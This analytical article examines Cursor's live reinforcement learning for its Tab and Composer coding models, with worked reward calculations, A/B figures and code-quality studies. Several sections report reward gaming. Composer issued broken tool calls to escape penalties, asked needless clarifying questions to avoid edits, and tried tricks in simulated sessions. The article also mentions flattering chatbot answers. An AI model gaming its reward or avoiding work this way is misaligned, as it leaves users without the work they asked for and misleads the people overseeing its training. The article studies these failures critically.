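The average has to come from the current model's own choices. Suppose programmers would accept suggestion A 60% of the time and suggestion B 50% of the time, so their average rewards are 0.35 and 0.25. The model shows A in 20% of cases and B in the rest. Under the formula, each unit of reward for A raises the log of A's odds by 0.8, while each unit for B lowers it by only 0.2. The stronger push makes up for A's rarity:

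(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.35) − (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.25) = +0.016

Training therefore moves the model towards A, the better suggestion. Now suppose that an update has brought the model to showing each suggestion half the time, but the developer reuses the old data. The pushes are now equally strong, at 0.5 each, but B still appears four times as often in the data:

(0.2 × 0.5 × 0.35) − (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25) = −0.065

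The model would move back towards B just because the old version showed it more often. With fresh data, the result would be +0.025. Developers can reweight old data to correct for this, but the correction becomes unreliable as the model moves further from the version that produced the data. Cursor instead collects new data after each update.

Once the model has stopped making a certain kind of suggestion, even fresh data can't show that users have started to want it. Tab at least learns from rejections, unlike the image generators that were trained only on the pictures users picked.

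### Fewer interruptions

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01).

Jain doesn't give the original acceptance rate, but suppose it was 30%. Out of 1,000 suggestions, programmers would have accepted 300 and rejected 700. With the new model, they would see 790 suggestions, accept 303 and reject 487. The main benefit was therefore fewer unwanted suggestions, about 30% fewer in this example.

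Withholding suggestions that programmers would have rejected could explain nearly all of the rise in the acceptance rate. If the model had dropped 210 such suggestions and changed nothing else, the rate would have risen by 27%. No real model could identify rejected suggestions that precisely, so the remaining suggestions probably became more acceptable too. They may have been better, or just shorter and safer.

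### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor later used live training for Composer, an agent that can search a codebase, edit files and run commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the new version on benchmarks and releases it if scores haven't dropped significantly.

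Cursor uses this live training on top of much more conventional training. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions, with rewards for code that is correct, concise and well engineered. Jackson and colleagues explain that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent. Composer 2's research lead, Federico Cassano, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model also sometimes recognises a simulated session and tries tricks to get a better reward. Live training avoids both problems because it uses real sessions.

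Jackson and colleagues don't list all the signals that make up the live reward. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two measures that Cursor uses to test changes to the software around its models. The first is the Keep Rate, the share of the agent's proposed code changes that remain in the user's codebase after a fixed time. The second uses a language model to judge from the user's replies whether they were satisfied. Moving on to the next feature is treated as a sign of satisfaction, and pasting in an error message as a sign of dissatisfaction.

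Cursor reported similar measures from an A/B test of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stayed in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but Jackson and colleagues don't report error bars, the number of users or the length of the trial. If 80% of the agent's edits had previously stayed in the code, a relative rise of 2.28% would be 1.8 percentage points. With 1,000 independent edits in each group, the difference would have a standard error of 1.8 points, so chance could easily explain the result. With 100,000, the standard error would be 0.18 points. Cursor has enough users for a large trial, but edits to the same project aren't independent, because one rewrite can remove many of them.

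The measures may also affect one another. People who wait less may complain less, even if the code is no better.

### Two ways of avoiding a bad reward

Live training twice taught Composer to avoid penalties without doing better work. The first case involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer began issuing broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts could never earn a negative reward.

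In this kind of training, discarding an example still affects what the model learns. Suppose Composer succeeds at a certain kind of task 20% of the time, earning +1 for success and −1 for failure. Genuine attempts average −0.6, so training makes them less probable. Because the probabilities of everything the model might do add up to 1, broken calls, which are discarded and so never penalized, become more probable. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they noticed the problem.

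The second problem was that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. This was harder to spot because asking is often useful, and Cursor wants Composer to do it when a request is ambiguous. But part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The reward also didn't penalise asking too many questions, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through its monitoring and changed the reward function to stop it. The post doesn't give the new formula.

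Tab's reward has the same structure, with zero for doing nothing and a penalty for a failed attempt. This works for Tab because the programmer was going to type the code anyway, but a person who has asked an agent to do a job loses much more if the agent does nothing.

The Keep Rate alone could have made the second problem look like progress. Suppose Composer makes one edit on each of 100 tasks, and users keep 90% of its edits on the 60 easy tasks and 50% on the 40 hard ones. They keep 74 edits in total. If Composer then asks questions instead of editing on half of the hard tasks, users keep 64 of 80 edits. The Keep Rate rises from 74% to 80%, while the number of useful edits falls by ten.

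Reward gaming also occurred in Cursor's simulated training. The Composer 2 report describes a model that began writing long chains of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal instead of its other tools. Cursor monitors training for such behaviour and adds new rewards when necessary. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, and found that this led to more reward gaming, which it detected with AI monitoring tools.

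It is unclear how much Cursor's newest models learn from users' live choices. The Free Press Journal's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6 With Focus On Agentic AI* describes the August 2026 model as trained on a mix of model-generated data and reinforcement learning tasks, and doesn't mention users' reactions.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities to game its reward, since it can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects or scores the data. But they argue that cheating is also easier to catch, because real users have work to finish and will notice it, whereas in a simulation the model just gets a higher score. Cursor can then use each attempt at cheating to improve the training.

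The argument holds only if, as Cursor puts it, "our reward truly captures what users want". In that case a higher reward would mean a better model by definition, and there would be nothing to game. Composer's two tricks worked because the reward did not capture what users wanted. Cursor's staff had to stop the rise in clarifying questions after looking at a separate statistic, the editing rate, because users' reactions, as Cursor scored them, had not stopped it.

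Real users still help expose faults they can see. An agent that breaks a program or keeps asking pointless questions will annoy people, and Cursor can look for the cause. Users are much less likely to react to a security hole or a messy design that makes next year's changes harder. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is too soon for most such problems to appear. ChatGPT's users likewise rewarded flattering answers before anyone could know whether the advice was good.

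Programmers may also be checking AI changes less. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that in Cursor's figures the share of AI changes committed without any manual step rose from about 10% to about 40% within a single month. If nobody has read an edit, the fact that it stayed in the codebase is weak evidence that it was good.

Users' satisfaction can also be misleading. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* describes a 2025 trial in which 16 experienced developers fixed real issues in large open-source projects, some with AI tools, mostly Cursor, and some without. The tools made them 19% slower, but afterwards they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones. The misjudgement is more relevant, because a reward based on users' impressions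 will include errors of this kind.

### What happens to accepted code

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), the largest independent study of Cursor's effect on code quality, found that problems accumulated after projects adopted it. The study matched 806 open-source projects that had added Cursor configuration files with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't, then compared how the two groups changed over time, which removes trends that affected both.

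In the first month, projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but this gain disappeared after two months. There were lasting increases of 30% in warnings from an automatic code checker and 42% in code complexity, and further analysis suggested that these slowed later development. A warning isn't necessarily a bug, and the adopting projects may have differed from the others in ways the matching didn't account for. Still, programmers had let this code into their projects, so their acceptance didn't prevent the rise in warnings and complexity.

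The data end in August 2025, before Cursor announced the new Tab model or released Composer, and many of the projects probably used models from other companies. The study therefore can't show whether live training has made code quality better or worse.

Other researchers have measured how long AI-written code lasts, which is close to what the Keep Rate measures. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed 648,959 lines from 215 open-source projects for at least five months. Code from AI agents was not modified sooner than human code in the same projects. Lines from supervised agents such as Copilot were modified at about three-quarters the rate of human lines when every pull request (a proposed set of changes) counted equally, but there was no significant difference when every line counted equally. Only 44 of the 1,470 agent pull requests came from Cursor, so this is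 mostly evidence about other tools.

Survival also doesn't show that code is correct. Programmers may change good code to add a feature, and leave bad code alone because nobody has looked at it. Xia and Miller found that agent code lasted about as long as human code but needed more bug fixes. In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) found that the difference in bug fixes depended on how researchers classified the reasons for changes.

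The follow-up's results also depended heavily on the statistical method. When the researchers treated every line as independent, code from Devin, an autonomous agent, was modified sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses across projects. That fell to three once they allowed for lines in the same project changing together. Cursor's figure for edits that stayed in the codebase could be just as sensitive to the method used, and Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they calculated it.

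Cursor could measure the long-term effect of its updates to Composer by keeping a random group of teams on one fixed version for six months while the others received each update. It could then compare bug fixes and security problems in the two groups' code. It would need to assign whole teams, because colleagues edit one another's code.
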